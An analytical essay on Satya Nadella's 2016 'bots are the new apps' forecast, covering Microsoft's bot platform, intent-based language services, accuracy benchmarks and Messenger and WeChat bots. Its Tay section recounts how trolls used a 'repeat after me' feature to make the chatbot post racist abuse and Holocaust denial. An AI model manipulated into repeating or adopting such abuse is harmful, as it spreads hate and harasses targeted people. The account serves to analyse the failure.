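# Satya Nadella's 2016 forecast that "bots are the new apps"

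## What Nadella said at Build 2016, a week after Tay

On 30 March 2016 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, opened Build, the company's annual conference for software developers, in San Francisco. He predicted that people would type or say what they wanted from a computer instead of opening an application and working through its menus. Small conversational programs called bots would do the work of applications and websites, and a personal assistant would deal with the bots on the user's behalf. Reporters at the event summarized this as "bots are the new apps". Seven days earlier Microsoft had released a chatbot, Tay, on Twitter, and had pulled it within a day because it was posting racist abuse.

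### Microsoft's position in early 2016

Microsoft needed a new way to reach people on their phones because few of them still used Windows phones. In July 2015 Microsoft (2015) announced a charge of about $7.6 billion on the phone business it had bought from Nokia, along with up to 7,800 job cuts, most of them in phones. The research firm Gartner (2016) estimated that Windows ran on 0.7% of the smartphones sold worldwide in the first quarter of 2016, down from 2.5% a year earlier. Android had 84.1% and Apple's iOS 14.8%, so almost every phone app ran on an operating system from Google or Apple.

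Messaging apps were growing. WhatsApp had just passed a billion users, more than double the number it had when Facebook bought it in 2014, and Facebook's own Messenger had 800 million, according to *Guess Which Messaging App Just Scored a Billion Users* (Meyer, 2016). WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, had 650 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2016). Microsoft owned Skype, which Nadella said had over 300 million users a month.

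A program that runs inside a chat window depends little on whose phone it is on, which was a large part of the appeal for Microsoft, a company with little presence in the phone market. Bailey (2016) noted in *Microsoft pitches smart chats with computers*, a report for the Associated Press, that Skype and Microsoft's assistant Cortana already ran on iPhones and Android phones. Ross MacMillan, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, told Bailey that connecting Cortana to other companies' bots could get people to use Microsoft's services more.

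Nadella made his case on stage with a story about the mother of Qi Lu, a senior Microsoft executive. The story appears in full in the official keynote transcript, Nadella and Myerson's *Satya Nadella and Terry Myerson* (2016). Lu's mother was 80 and lived in China. At her son's urging she had tried to use computers, but she found it hard to get from one website to another and did not like clicking on links. She also had trouble finding the right phone app, though she did use text messages. She could then use WeChat to talk to people and to deal with businesses and bots.

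For Nadella this showed "the power of human language". The story suggests something narrower, that one familiar window is easier to cope with than many unfamiliar ones. He did not say whether she typed sentences to those businesses or tapped buttons inside the chat, and language would have replaced menus only if she typed.

### The forecast

Microsoft called its idea "Conversation as a Platform" (Nadella also said "Conversations"). In the software industry, a platform is something outside developers build products on, as they had with Windows. In Microsoft's plan, they would now build on conversation itself. People would use software by conversing with assistants and bots, and developers would make the bots with the Bot Framework, a toolkit Microsoft released the same day.

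In 2016, "bot" meant a program that offered the functions of one business or service through chat. A hotel chain's bot booked rooms, and a bakery's bot took cake orders. A digital assistant, such as Microsoft's Cortana or Apple's better-known Siri, helped one person with many tasks. It had access to that person's calendar, mail and habits, and could call on other software. Bots and assistants differed more in role than in technology, and Nadella later described Cortana as a special form of bot.

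The forecast takes up only a few sentences of a keynote that lasted nearly three hours. Nadella said bots "are like new applications that you converse with". He said people would talk to each other, to their assistants and to bots, and assistants would call on bots for their users. He summed up the platform by saying that "human language is the new UI layer" (the user interface, the part of a program that a person sees and operates). He again compared bots to new applications, and described digital assistants as "meta apps or like the new browsers".

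The transcript has "like new applications" where the slogan has "the new apps". Bailey and a USA Today report on the website of the television station KSDK both quote the slogan as Nadella's own words. The transcript may not be exact. It has Nadella asking for technology that is "more inclusive and impactful", while Bailey and ITPro's *Build 2016* (2016) both have "inclusive and respectful". About four months later, Microsoft itself used the words "bots are the new apps" to describe Nadella's vision in a blog post, *Progress in the shift to conversational computing* (2016).

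The missing "like" doesn't change what Nadella meant, because he left the word out himself twice in the same speech. He wanted every developer to "build bots as the new applications for every business and every service". He also described "the world of bots, the new applications", in which people would use Skype to hire a cab or book a ticket, as they had "done historically with applications and websites". Users would no longer have to hunt through "pages and pages of websites or apps". He never quite said that bots would replace apps, but he strongly implied it.

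In July, at a conference for Microsoft's business partners in Toronto, Nadella was more careful about the order of events. He predicted that pretty much everyone then building mobile apps, desktop apps or websites would "build bots as the new interface" (Nadella, 2016, *Satya Nadella*). He said conversational interfaces would begin as "an additional entry point" on existing devices, much as the web had begun on the desktop PC, and would change how everybody experienced computing only over time. VentureBeat understood him to mean that bots would add to apps for now and that human language would become the new interface later.

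Nadella's claim about bots has a weak version, in which every business adds a bot and keeps its app, and a strong version, in which customers stop opening the app and deal with the business through the bot. In his Toronto speech, he predicted the weak version first and leaned towards the strong one in the long run. The keynote mostly presented the strong version, although even there Cortana passed some tasks to ordinary phone apps.

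Nadella did not say how long the change would take, only that his audience would see this world "in the years to come" and that the platform was in its very early days. He also gave no measure of success, such as a number of bots, a share of bookings or orders, or a date by which people would delete their apps. He did compare the change to earlier shifts of platform, and thought it could have as profound an impact as the graphical user interface, the web and touch on mobile phones. That is a very high standard, since each of those changed what most people did with a computer every day. But because he set no deadline, nobody could have shown the forecast to be wrong in 2017 or 2018, however badly bots were doing.

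It is easier to judge in parts. The forecast makes three claims:

- The interface claim: human language becomes the new layer through which people use computers.
- The apps claim: bots take the role of applications and websites.
- The assistant claim: a digital assistant becomes the new browser, the program that a person goes to first and that calls on bots for its user.

These claims can come true separately. People could talk to their computers and still open apps to get things done. An assistant could become everyone's starting point and reach services without using bots. But Nadella's version of the assistant claim depends on the apps claim, because his assistant would need bots to call on. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft's Future Involves A Lot of Talking*, wrote on the day of the speech that the vision would fail, however clever Cortana was, unless outside programmers built capable bots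 for it to work with.

ITPro's reporter gave the most modest and perhaps the most useful interpretation. The reporter described a bot as a "very simple app", or better, a search result that let people do what they wanted instead of sending them to a web page to find the right tool.

### Tay

Tay, the bot that most people had heard of that week, was of another sort. It grew out of XiaoIce, a chatbot that Microsoft ran in China and that people talked to for company and amusement. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote in the company's apology for Tay, *Learning from Tay's introduction*, that some 40 million people were using XiaoIce. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, a Fortune report (Vanian, 2016), gives a lower figure, saying that XiaoIce chatted with 15 million of its 40 million followers on the social network Weibo. Lee's team used Tay to test whether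 such a bot would be as captivating in a very different culture.

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit released Tay, a chatbot with the manner of a teenage girl, on 23 March 2016. Microsoft aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24, who could talk to it on Twitter and the messaging app Kik. The company had built Tay's replies from public data, with some help from improvisational comedians, and promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

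Trolls found Tay almost at once. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog that pieced together the day's events, dates the first thread about Tay on /pol/, a board of the anonymous forum 4chan, to 11 a.m. on launch day. Users there attacked the bot enthusiastically but more or less at random, and showed no sign of knowing how it worked. Their efforts worked because of a game in which Tay, when told to "repeat after me", would post whatever the user typed next.

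BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* traced how one user found this. The user first tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark, but Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such things. The user then started the repeating game and got the remark. Tay could also circle a face in a photograph and add a caption, so people sent it pictures of Hitler. By the end of the day, Tay had denied the Holocaust, called for a race war and insulted a female game developer who had already been the target of a harassment campaign.

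Deleting the worst posts was not enough, so Microsoft took Tay offline after less than 16 hours, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a teaching case from the University of Texas. Tay's last message, which Snopes (2016) preserved, was a cheerful note that it needed sleep after so many conversations.

### What went wrong, and who said so

Microsoft gave two different explanations in two days. On 24 March it blamed learning, telling reporters that Tay was a machine learning project and that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", a statement quoted in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016). On 25 March Lee apologised and instead blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that "exploited a vulnerability in Tay" in its first 24 hours. He said the team had built in "a lot of filtering", run studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested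 the bot, but that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

Lee did not say what the vulnerability was, as Vanian and the BBC's *Tay* both noted at the time. The repeating game is the obvious candidate, and the posts that BuzzFeed News collected strongly support it, but this explanation comes from reporters and bloggers, not from Lee's apology. Some early press guesses were wrong, or at least too strong. Ingram wrote that Microsoft had apparently installed no automatic filters for racist terms or common expletives. Lee's account contradicts this, and so did BuzzFeed News' sources inside the company, who said that Tay had some filters for vulgarity and the like.

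It is harder to say whether Tay learned the abuse or only echoed it. Most coverage assumed it had learned. *Repeat After Me*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objected that nobody had taught Tay anything, because bullies had dictated sentences word for word through what amounted to an unlocked back door and the bot had repeated them. This seems plainly right for the posts that came out of the repeating game.

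The repeating game does not explain every post. According to a later retrospective in the AI Incident Database, Tay also picked up some of the trolls' language and used it unprompted. In its example, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied with a line about Hitler. Ethics Unwrapped describes a case between repetition and unprompted use, in which a user suggested to Tay that Jews were probably behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Tay soon posted the same claim as fact. Neither example proves that Tay learned from trolls. A bot whose replies come from public data might produce a sentence about Hitler without a troll having recently supplied one. Most likely, the repeating game produced most of the notorious posts, and learning or bad source material produced some of the rest.

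An engineer can remove a repeat command in an afternoon, but a bot that learns in public from anyone who talks to it has a problem in its basic design. Lee partly conceded this when he wrote that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people".

Vanian attributed the difference between XiaoIce and Tay to censorship, reasoning that XiaoIce had learned from a Chinese internet where the authorities would probably have shut the trolls down. This is plausible, but it is a reporter's inference. A few days later, Nadella treated the question as open.

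### Tay at the keynote

Tay started posting again at around 3 a.m. Eastern time on 30 March, according to The Week's *Microsoft's racist chatbot briefly returned to Twitter. It did not go well*. It was midnight in San Francisco, where Nadella was due to give his keynote that morning. One post was about smoking drugs in front of the police. Tay then got stuck in a loop and posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, as Meyer (2016) described in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously*. The account then went private.

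A Microsoft representative said that testers had "inadvertently activated" Tay for a short time, according to The Star's *Microsoft's artificial intelligence 'chatbot' messes up again on Twitter* (2016). This second failure resulted from an operational mistake, not from trolls.

The damage Tay did to Microsoft's reputation is very unlikely to have prompted the company to announce Conversation as a Platform. The keynote included a working developer toolkit, a new version of Skype and demonstrations with outside companies such as the hotel chain Westin, which would have taken more than a week to prepare. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* suggests that the damage may have led to the announcement a few hours later.

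Nadella discussed Tay briefly while setting out principles for building AI. He said technology should get "the best of humanity, not the worst", and that Microsoft had quickly realised Tay was "not up to this mark", so "we're back to the drawing board". The audience of developers laughed. He called Tay a "social bot" and said Microsoft would keep running XiaoIce and a similar bot in Japan, and try to learn why they "work differently".

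The label "social bot" was accurate, though it was also convenient for Nadella, who was about to announce a bot platform. Tay was made to chat. It could not book a room, take a payment or look up an order, and nobody used it in place of an app. Its failure is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that bots are the new apps. A bot that takes pizza orders only has to do a few things, and it need not repeat strangers' opinions in public. In the pizza-ordering bot that Nadella's colleagues showed that morning, the developer decided whether the bot should accept a new slang word, whereas nobody at Microsoft reviewed what Tay picked up from the public before Tay used it.

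Tay bears on the interface claim in only one way. A menu's designer has seen every choice it offers, but a program that accepts any sentence also accepts sentences from people who want to break it. Microsoft had filters, user studies and experience with XiaoIce, yet it failed to foresee what those people would try within a day of Tay's release. That failure was relevant to any bank or airline thinking about putting its name on a bot.

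Lee wrote in his apology that the challenges were "just as much social as they are technical". He said no company could predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, so it had to test with many people, often in public, and go step by step. This was a slightly odd argument to make in an apology for a public test that had gone wrong, but Lee was stressing caution and a gradual pace. He promised to bring Tay back only once Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. Microsoft never brought it back, and in December 2016 released a successor called Zo. Nadella later said that Tay had had "a great influence on how Microsoft is approaching AI".

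## Human language as the interface

For language to replace menus, a program has to turn whatever a person types into an action it can carry out. In March 2016, people did very little of their computing through language. According to the keynote transcript by Nadella and Myerson, the Cortana team said the assistant received a million voice questions a day, and Windows 10 had over 270 million active users. Even if every question came from a Windows 10 user, that was one question a day for about every 270 users.

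### How a 2016 bot handled a sentence

A bot had a short list of tasks it could perform, which developers called intents, and its software tried to match each message to one of them. Ordering a pizza was one intent, and cancelling an order was another. Each intent had slots for the details the bot needed before it could act, such as the size, crust, topping, quantity and address for a pizza order.

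An order typically went like this:

1. The customer writes "please send me a large pepperoni pizza". A classifier, which is a program trained on example sentences, picks the likeliest intent and gives it a confidence score.
2. The software looks for words that fill slots. "Large" goes in as the size and "pepperoni" as the topping.
3. The bot checks which slots are still empty and asks about them, usually one at a time.
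4. It reads the order back. If the customer agrees, it sends the order to the restaurant's ordering system.
5. If the confidence score is too low, or the answers don't fit the slots, the bot asks the customer to rephrase or hands the conversation to a person.

Microsoft's service for the first two steps was LUIS, the Language Understanding Intelligent Service. According to Microsoft, a developer needed no knowledge of machine learning to use it. The developer defined the intents and the "entities" (Microsoft's word for the details that fill slots), typed in sample sentences, tested the result and published it. After publishing, the developer read what customers had written and used it to improve the model. LUIS only labelled sentences, and the developer had to program everything the bot did next.

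*Evaluating Natural Language Understanding Services for Conversational Question Answering Systems* (Braun, Hernandez Mendez and colleagues, 2017) describes how LUIS interpreted a question about trains. LUIS classified the intent as "FindConnection" with 97% confidence and labelled "next" as a criterion, "train" as a vehicle, and the stations Universität and Max-Weber-Platz as the start and destination.

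Handing customers over to a human agent was awkward too. People who wrote to the florist 1-800-Flowers on Facebook Messenger often got one reply from a bot and another from an agent in the same thread, according to Weinberg's *Bots and Humans Strain to Get Along on Messenger, Twitter*.

### The pizza bots at the keynote

Microsoft's demonstrations showed how much of this work developers had to do by hand. Dan Driscoll, who introduced the Bot Framework, began with a bot that used no natural language. He typed "/order", which worked like pressing a button, and the bot ordered a medium hand-tossed pizza with spinach and mushrooms from Domino's, using an address and a credit card that he had put in the code.

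Driscoll then added Microsoft's dialogue toolkit, which took the customer through the blanks in sequence and asked for confirmation before sending anything to Domino's. This was more useful, but the customer was still filling out a form, one question at a time.

A colleague then demonstrated experimental tools for interpreting ordinary sentences. Her bot picked out the size and topping in "please send me a large pepperoni pizza" and asked which crust she wanted. It used a rule with slots for the quantity, size and topping, and a dictionary that treated "order" and "buy" like "deliver". She said such rules became very complex to manage as more people used a bot, so Microsoft also offered to train a model on the rules and collected sentences.

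One of those sentences was an order for three large pepperoni pizzas "to my crib". The software did not recognize the slang for home, so she tagged "crib" as a location by hand. Then she asked for a pizza to "Moscone at 2:00". The bot replied that it didn't understand and passed the order to a human worker, whose screen showed that the software had labelled Moscone as a person. The guess was reasonable, since San Francisco once had a mayor called George Moscone, but she meant the Moscone Center, where the audience was sitting. The worker corrected the label with a click, and the software then asked whether the address was the Moscone Center.

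Microsoft presented these corrections as a selling point because people who couldn't program could make them. But the method was hard to extend, because customers can refer to an address in any number of ways, and tagging "crib" doesn't help a bot recognize "my place", "the office" or "same address as last time".

### How accurate the language services were

Small error rates add up quickly when an order has several parts. If an order has five parts and the software reads each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole order right 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 99% per part, it gets the whole order right 95% of the time.

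Real errors tend to occur together in muddled sentences rather than independently, so more orders are fully correct than the calculation suggests. A bot can also ask about an empty slot, and a customer can catch a wrong one when the bot reads the order back. But each repair requires another message from the customer.

Braun and colleagues compared LUIS with three rivals using nearly 500 questions, 206 from users of a working public transport bot and the rest from two question-and-answer websites. They trained each service on some of the questions and tested it on the others. They scored each service by F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the service's labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels it found. LUIS scored highest, with 0.916.

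That was a fairly easy test. The transport questions had only two possible intents, and the people asking them knew they were writing to a bot, so they may have kept their wording simple. On the questions about web applications, which had more intents and only 30 training examples, LUIS scored about 0.73.

In *Benchmarking Natural Language Understanding Services for building Conversational Agents* (2019), Liu, Eshghi and colleagues tested services on work closer to a general assistant's. They paid people online to type what they would say to a household robot about alarms, music, email, takeaway food and many other topics, which gave them 64 intents and 54 types of detail. LUIS accepted at most 10,000 training sentences, so they cut the collection to 11,036 and trained each service on nine tenths of it. They tested the service on the remaining tenth, and ran the whole process ten times with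 a different tenth held out each time.

LUIS scored 0.855 on intents. Since each sentence had one correct intent, it misjudged roughly one sentence in seven. Its score on details, 0.777, was the best of the four services, but it missed more than a quarter of them. If a pizza bot found each of an order's five details at the same rate, 20% of its orders would be complete at the first attempt. A real pizza bot would do better because it handles only one subject, while the household robot had 21.

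| Service | Braun and colleagues, overall F-score | Liu and colleagues, intents and details combined |
|---|---|---|
| LUIS (Microsoft) | 0.916 | 0.821 |
| Rasa (open source) | 0.821 | 0.822 |
| Watson (IBM) | 0.752 | 0.657 |
| API.ai, later Dialogflow (Google) | 0.687 | 0.811 |

The ranking of the services means little, because the differences that Braun and colleagues found were not statistically significant, and *A Comparison of Natural Language Understanding Platforms for Chatbots in Software Engineering* (2020) ranked LUIS last of the same four on questions from programmers. Two limits that Liu and colleagues found in all four services matter more for the interface claim. None could recognize two requests in one sentence, and none used the earlier conversation to interpret a new message. People constantly combine requests and refer back to what was said before. A bot could understand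 a customer who replied "the same, but without olives" only if the developer had written extra code to remember the last order.

### The report that bots met 30% of requests

In February 2017, the technology press reported that Facebook's bots could meet only about 30% of requests without human help. The figure came from Cory Weinberg's *How Messenger and "M" Are Shifting Gears*, published by The Information, a subscription news site. Facebook had opened Messenger to other companies' bots in April 2016 and was also testing its own assistant, M, with thousands of people in California. Weinberg wrote that both the bots and M had difficulty meeting requests without human help.

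The retellings differ on what Facebook had tested. Naked Security's *Facebook or Google* (2017), quoting The Register, attributes the 30% to "the technology". MediaPost's *Facebook Chatbots Hit 70% Failure Rate* applies it to the bots "in aggregate". Dice's *Bots* refers to tests of chatbots on Messenger but misquotes the result as bots meeting 30% of requests "with human agents". Digiday's *Drop it like it's bot* says Facebook itself announced a 70% failure rate, although MediaPost had asked the company about the story and received no reply in time.

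None of the four gives the number of requests, the tasks or the bots involved. Those details matter because developers had built more than 30,000 Messenger bots by September 2016, and a florist's bot had a far easier job than M, which took orders for piñatas. "Failure rate" is also a poor description, because if a person steps in and finishes the order, the customer still gets the flowers, even though the company doesn't save the wages it hoped to. The 30% may well be accurate for whatever Facebook tested, but it doesn't show how well a typical bot did.

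An earlier report in The Information helps explain why progress was slow. Human workers carried out most of M's tasks, and Facebook expected its software to learn from their work. Facebook's researchers first estimated that M would need tens of thousands of requests before it could book a restaurant without human help. They later raised the estimate to many millions, according to a person who knew about the planning.

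The shopping technology company Retale commissioned a survey of about 500 people aged 18 to 34 in December 2016. Of those who had used a chatbot, 55% said its biggest challenge was understanding their requests accurately, MediaPost reported.

### Facebook's turn to menus and buttons

Facebook dealt with the problem by letting people type less. In March 2017 it gave bots nested menus and let developers hide the text box. *Messenger Platform 1.4* (He, 2017) told developers they could now build a simple bot "without having to interpret free-form input from the user". MarTech's *Facebook Messenger adds option for chatbots to avoid chatting* pointed out that the result was close to a bare-bones mobile app or website.

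Dice linked the new strategy to the 30% figure, but the move towards buttons had started much earlier. Developers could use some buttons from the launch, and in July 2016 Facebook's *Bots for Messenger updates* announced a permanent menu and "quick replies", which are ready-made answers to tap. Before then, users often had to remember text commands such as NEXT to see more, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook Messenger now offers a more dynamic persistent menu for bot developers*.

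Even with better language software, bots would have had reason to use menus. In Newton's interview *Facebook Messenger's David Marcus on the rocky rollout of bots*, from the week of the launch, Marcus, the head of Messenger, said people facing an empty thread had no idea what to do. Customers can see what an app is for from its buttons, but with an empty text box they have to guess.

Syd Lawrence, who ran a company called The Bot Platform, went further in The Register's *Confirmed*, saying that "No one wants to talk to a chatbot" and that people preferred pressing buttons to typing. He sold bots that worked with buttons and cited no study of users.

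This was a clear setback for the interface claim, since Facebook kept the chat window and made the language optional.

### What large language models changed

LUIS had to learn each intent from sentences that a developer had labelled. It needed more examples than its successor to generalize, according to Microsoft's *Migrate from Language Understanding (LUIS) to conversational language understanding (CLU)*. A large language model (LLM) has learned most of what it needs before a developer starts work.

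The model's developer first trains a neural network on an enormous amount of general text. The network repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, and training adjusts it to make the actual next word more probable. Predicting text well requires a lot of knowledge about how people write and what they write about, including that "crib" can mean a home and that the Moscone Center is a building in San Francisco.

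A model trained only this way continues text and does not reliably do what someone asks. So the company trains it further on instructions paired with good responses. It also has people compare responses to the same request, and trains the model to produce the kind they prefer.

A restaurant's developer can describe the menu, the rules and the available actions to a language model in ordinary prose, without listing the intents or collecting fifty ways of asking for a pizza. The model works from the conversation so far as well as the latest message, so the developer no longer has to treat "the same, but without olives" or an order that includes a question about opening hours as a special case. Once the model has the details, it can write them in the fixed format that the ordering system needs.

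Microsoft's documentation for conversational language understanding (CLU), the successor to LUIS, describes both an older method and a newer one that uses an LLM. With the older method, the developer defines the intents, labels example sentences, trains a model, checks its performance and improves it. With the LLM method, the developer describes each intent in words and deploys the model. *Announcing the Extension of Some Language Understanding Intelligence Service (LUIS) Functionality* (PeytonFraser, 2025), a Microsoft blog post, advertises this as requiring "no training". The change is only partial, since the developer still has to decide what the intents are.

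Microsoft stopped accepting new LUIS projects in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's success cannot have been the original reason for closing the service. LUIS shut down completely on 31 March 2026, ten years and a day after Nadella's keynote. Microsoft will also retire CLU in March 2029 and tells developers to start new projects with the models on its Foundry platform. For old bots that still depend on LUIS, Microsoft suggests replacements such as OpenAI's models combined with retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and supplies them to the model.

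Microsoft sells access to these models, so it has a financial interest in the advice it gives. Still, it is giving up two of its own products built around intents, which is fairly strong evidence that it sees little future in the method.

Ambiguous requests are still a problem. Liu and colleagues give the example "play space invaders please", which could refer to a song or a game. Training on general text can't settle which one a particular customer means, so the software needs to know more about the customer or ask.

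LLMs also fail less visibly than the pizza bot at the keynote, whose reply showed that it was stuck on "Moscone." An LLM that lacks a detail may fill in a plausible one, such as a crust the customer didn't choose, and the order will look normal. Careful developers therefore keep parts of the 2016 design, such as a list of required details and a confirmation before payment. Long tasks need particular care because each step adds a chance of error. If software gets each of twenty steps right 99% of the time, independently, it gets the whole task right only 82% of the time.

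Hostile users, who caused Tay's failure, are also still a problem. A customer can try to persuade a model to give a refund that the company's rules forbid.

### Typing against tapping

A bot that understands everything can still be slow to use. "Please send me a large pepperoni pizza" is 38 characters long, and the bot at the keynote then had to ask about the crust. Choosing the size, topping and crust on an ordering screen takes three taps. The screen can also show prices, and toppings the customer hadn't thought of. Chat is a poor way to compare twenty options because the customer has to read them in a column of messages and remember the earlier ones.

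People made this complaint about Messenger's bots from the start. A Verge report on bots at Facebook's F8 conference accepted that they were not necessarily faster than doing the task oneself, but argued that their short-term value lay in automation. Poncho, a weather bot, offered to send a report every morning and evening so users wouldn't have to ask. Someone at work could order food by typing a few words over 10 or 20 minutes. The food example gives the interface claim some support, but the weather example gives it little, because an ordinary app can send a weather report too.

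The case for language is stronger when there are too many possible requests to fit on a menu. In the Cortana demonstration at the keynote, the presenter said "Send Chuck the PowerPoint that I worked on last night", and later asked which toy store he had visited during the previous year's conference. Sending the file by hand means finding it, starting an email, attaching it and choosing the recipient, so one sentence is probably quicker even for a slow typist.

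Speaking avoids typing, but speech recognition can introduce its own errors. In another of the keynote's demonstrations, ordinary speech recognition transcribed a child's words about giants as something about dancing, and Microsoft needed a version trained on children's speech to transcribe them correctly. Even perfect speech recognition is little help to someone on a crowded train who would rather not say an address aloud.

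The popularity of buttons in 2017 is weak evidence of what people prefer today. Typing to a bot was tiresome then, partly because typing on a phone is slow and partly because the bot often misunderstood. LLMs misunderstand far less often, but typing on a phone is still slow. People should therefore prefer language for requests that are hard to put on a menu, and buttons for short, familiar choices.

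In Microsoft's 2016 Skype demonstration, the presenter spoke a sentence to block out the dates of a trip to Dublin. When the Westin hotel bot suggested some rooms, she picked one on the screen.

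## Bots in place of apps

The presenter tapped a room in the Westin bot without opening a Westin app or website. A bot can replace an app even if its customers mostly press buttons, so Facebook's return to menus counted against the claim that conversation would become the interface more than against the claim that bots would replace apps. The second claim depends on whether people stopped using the apps.

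### One bot for many messaging services

In 2016 a company that wanted to be on people's phones usually built one app for iPhones and another for Android, and then had to persuade customers to install it. A bot ran on the company's own server or in a data center. Microsoft's *What is the Bot Framework SDK?* suggests thinking of a bot as a web application with a conversational interface. (An SDK, or software development kit, is a set of tools for programmers.)

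When a customer messaged the bot in Skype, a Microsoft relay called the Bot Connector converted the message to a standard format and passed it to the bot. The bot identified the request, called the company's booking or ordering system and sent its answer back through the relay. Messages from Slack or Facebook Messenger arrived in the same format, so the developer had to write the bot only once. Microsoft said the framework also handled text messages, the messaging app Kik and Office 365 mail.

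Customers searched for a bot and started typing, without installing anything. Microsoft kept a public directory of bots. Building a bot could also be quick. At a Skype event in June 2016, participants made dozens in less than two days. That summer Skype gained a bot from the travel site Hipmunk that let a group of friends vote on a trip, and one from Skyscanner that returned live flight prices.

Facebook opened Messenger to bots on 12 April 2016, two weeks after Nadella's speech. *Facebook Welcomes 'Chat Bots' to Its Messenger App* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reported that Messenger then had 900 million monthly users. The bots could send news, weather, receipts and shipping notices, or answer customers' questions. Facebook wanted companies to pay to reach Messenger's users, according to Scientific American's *Facebook Messenger Looks to Shed Bot Baggage*.

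Businesses had a good commercial reason to offer bots in messaging apps. The research firm Forrester (2016) noted that consumers spent 84% of their time in just five apps each month. Those five probably included a messaging app but would not include a florist's app.

### Many developers, few active bots

VentureBeat reported that more than 45,000 developers were using the Bot Framework later in 2016, compared with roughly 34,000 on Messenger. By May 2018, almost 300,000 had used Microsoft's bot service.

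In the same month, according to VentureBeat, the Bot Framework had only about 30,000 monthly active bots, or one for every ten developers who had tried the service. Most of those developers had presumably experimented and left. Messenger did better, with 300,000 active bots from 200,000 developers. But a bot can be "active" with very few customers, so these figures don't show how much business bots did.

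The number of bots on Messenger then stopped growing. Facebook again reported 300,000 in October 2018, which Vanian (2018), in *Here's What's New in Facebook's Revamped Messenger*, took as a sign that businesses had stalled their bot projects. Over the same months, messages between companies and Messenger users rose from 8 billion to 10 billion. Companies' staff could also answer customers in Messenger, so chat with businesses may have been growing while the number of bots was not.

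Some well-known brands had already lost interest. Digiday reported that the clothing retailer Everlane, one of Messenger's first partners, announced in early 2017 that it would go back to email. Customers of Spring, a shopping service, found its bot hard to use and less personal than they expected. Bots with a narrow job fared better. An advertising executive whose agency built Taco Bell's bot said it met a real need by taking group orders from an office's Slack chat.

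Facebook then made bots harder to come across. In August 2019 it told developers that it would phase out Discover, the tab where people could browse for businesses and bots (Helwick, 2019, *Messenger Updates Platform and Launches New Tools to Drive More Valuable Conversations*). Customers could still find a business through search, links and advertisements.

Skype stopped accepting new bots after 31 October 2019, though Microsoft kept the existing ones running. A developer's forum post, *Unable to add bot as Skype contact*, cites a December 2023 notice from Skype that it was accepting third-party bots again, but the developer couldn't get one to work. Microsoft closed Skype on 5 May 2025, according to the company's *Skype is retiring in May 2025*.

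Microsoft has also archived the Bot Framework SDK, and stopped answering support requests for it on 31 December 2025. Its replacement is the Microsoft 365 Agents SDK, which keeps the idea of building something once and offering it through many channels. Microsoft's *Azure Bot Framework SDK to Agents SDK migration guidance* says that general-purpose LLMs replace the old language-generation tools. The framework's end is weak evidence against the claim that bots are the new apps, because Microsoft gave up the 2016 technology but went on selling a newer version of the same plan.

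### What better language software could not fix

At the time, people mostly blamed the failure of bots to replace apps on misunderstood requests. Messenger's bots reportedly met only 30% of requests without human help. But several other problems would have remained even if every bot had understood every sentence.

People had to know that a bot existed before they could use it, and MakeUseOf complained that Messenger had no central place to find bots. Search helps only customers who already have a company in mind, and they can just as easily open its website. A directory also has limits, since few people browse a list of thousands of bots looking for something to do. App stores have the same problem, and making bots easier to install didn't solve it.

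Bots also had to keep their users. İlker Köksal, head of the analytics company BotAnalytics, told VentureBeat that about 40% of users never got past the first text and another 25% left after the second message. Only about 7% remained after a month. Dashbot, a competitor, reported much higher retention. Its *We often hear people asking about retention* (2017) found that bots on its service kept users for 30 days about as well as mobile apps did, and cited a 36% rate for apps.

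The two companies may have measured different things. Dashbot used a generous measure, counting anyone who returned at any point in the 30 days after a first visit. Köksal's definition isn't clear from the VentureBeat article, and a stricter one could produce a far lower number from the same users. Both companies sold analytics to bot makers, so neither had a random sample of bots. Bots may have retained users about as well as the average app, but that would still have been too little to pull customers away from an app they already used.

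The third difficulty was that apps and phones already did many of these jobs well. Poncho, the weather bot, was funny and accurate, but its users could get a forecast from Siri or the home screen with less effort. Its makers made it more successful by studying its most loyal users and learning that they wanted warnings of unusual weather, such as rain in the next ten minutes. These warnings met a need that apps and phones had not, and they required no advance in language software. The 1-800-Flowers bot also worked well, according to Digiday, but it didn't show everything a website might.

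Companies had their own reasons for keeping customers in an app. Input pointed out that food delivery services such as DoorDash and Uber Eats wanted control of their own apps. Facebook's rules show why a business might want that control. From January 2020, a business had 24 hours to reply freely to a customer on Messenger. After that it could send only certain kinds of message, such as a delivery update, or buy a sponsored one. Facebook had some justification, because businesses had misused an earlier arrangement, but a company that replaced its app with a Messenger bot would have had to accept whatever Facebook decided.

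### Grover's argument from WeChat

Some people expected problems from the start. Andrew Brust, a strategist at the analytics company Datameer, found Microsoft's demonstrations substantive but said in CRN's *Get Ready For The Bots* that asking everyone to start writing bots seemed "a bit naïve". Forrester listed convenience as a hurdle because bots would have to serve people better than what they already had.

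Dan Grover, who worked on WeChat in China, made the best of the early criticisms. In *Conversational UIs* (Grover 2016), published three weeks after Nadella's speech, he argued that Silicon Valley had misunderstood why WeChat was so successful. WeChat had let businesses open "official accounts" in 2012, and by 2016 there were over 8 million of them. The early ones were crude bots. Customers of China Southern Airlines typed a number to choose a service, as on a telephone menu, because typing a full request in Chinese would have been worse.

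WeChat then added features that improved the conversation, including speech recognition and software that picked names out of a sentence. It also added features that let people avoid the conversation. Businesses got a fixed menu at the bottom of the chat and web pages that opened inside WeChat, where the customer was already identified and could pay. Grover wrote that the menus and web pages were far more successful than the conversational features.

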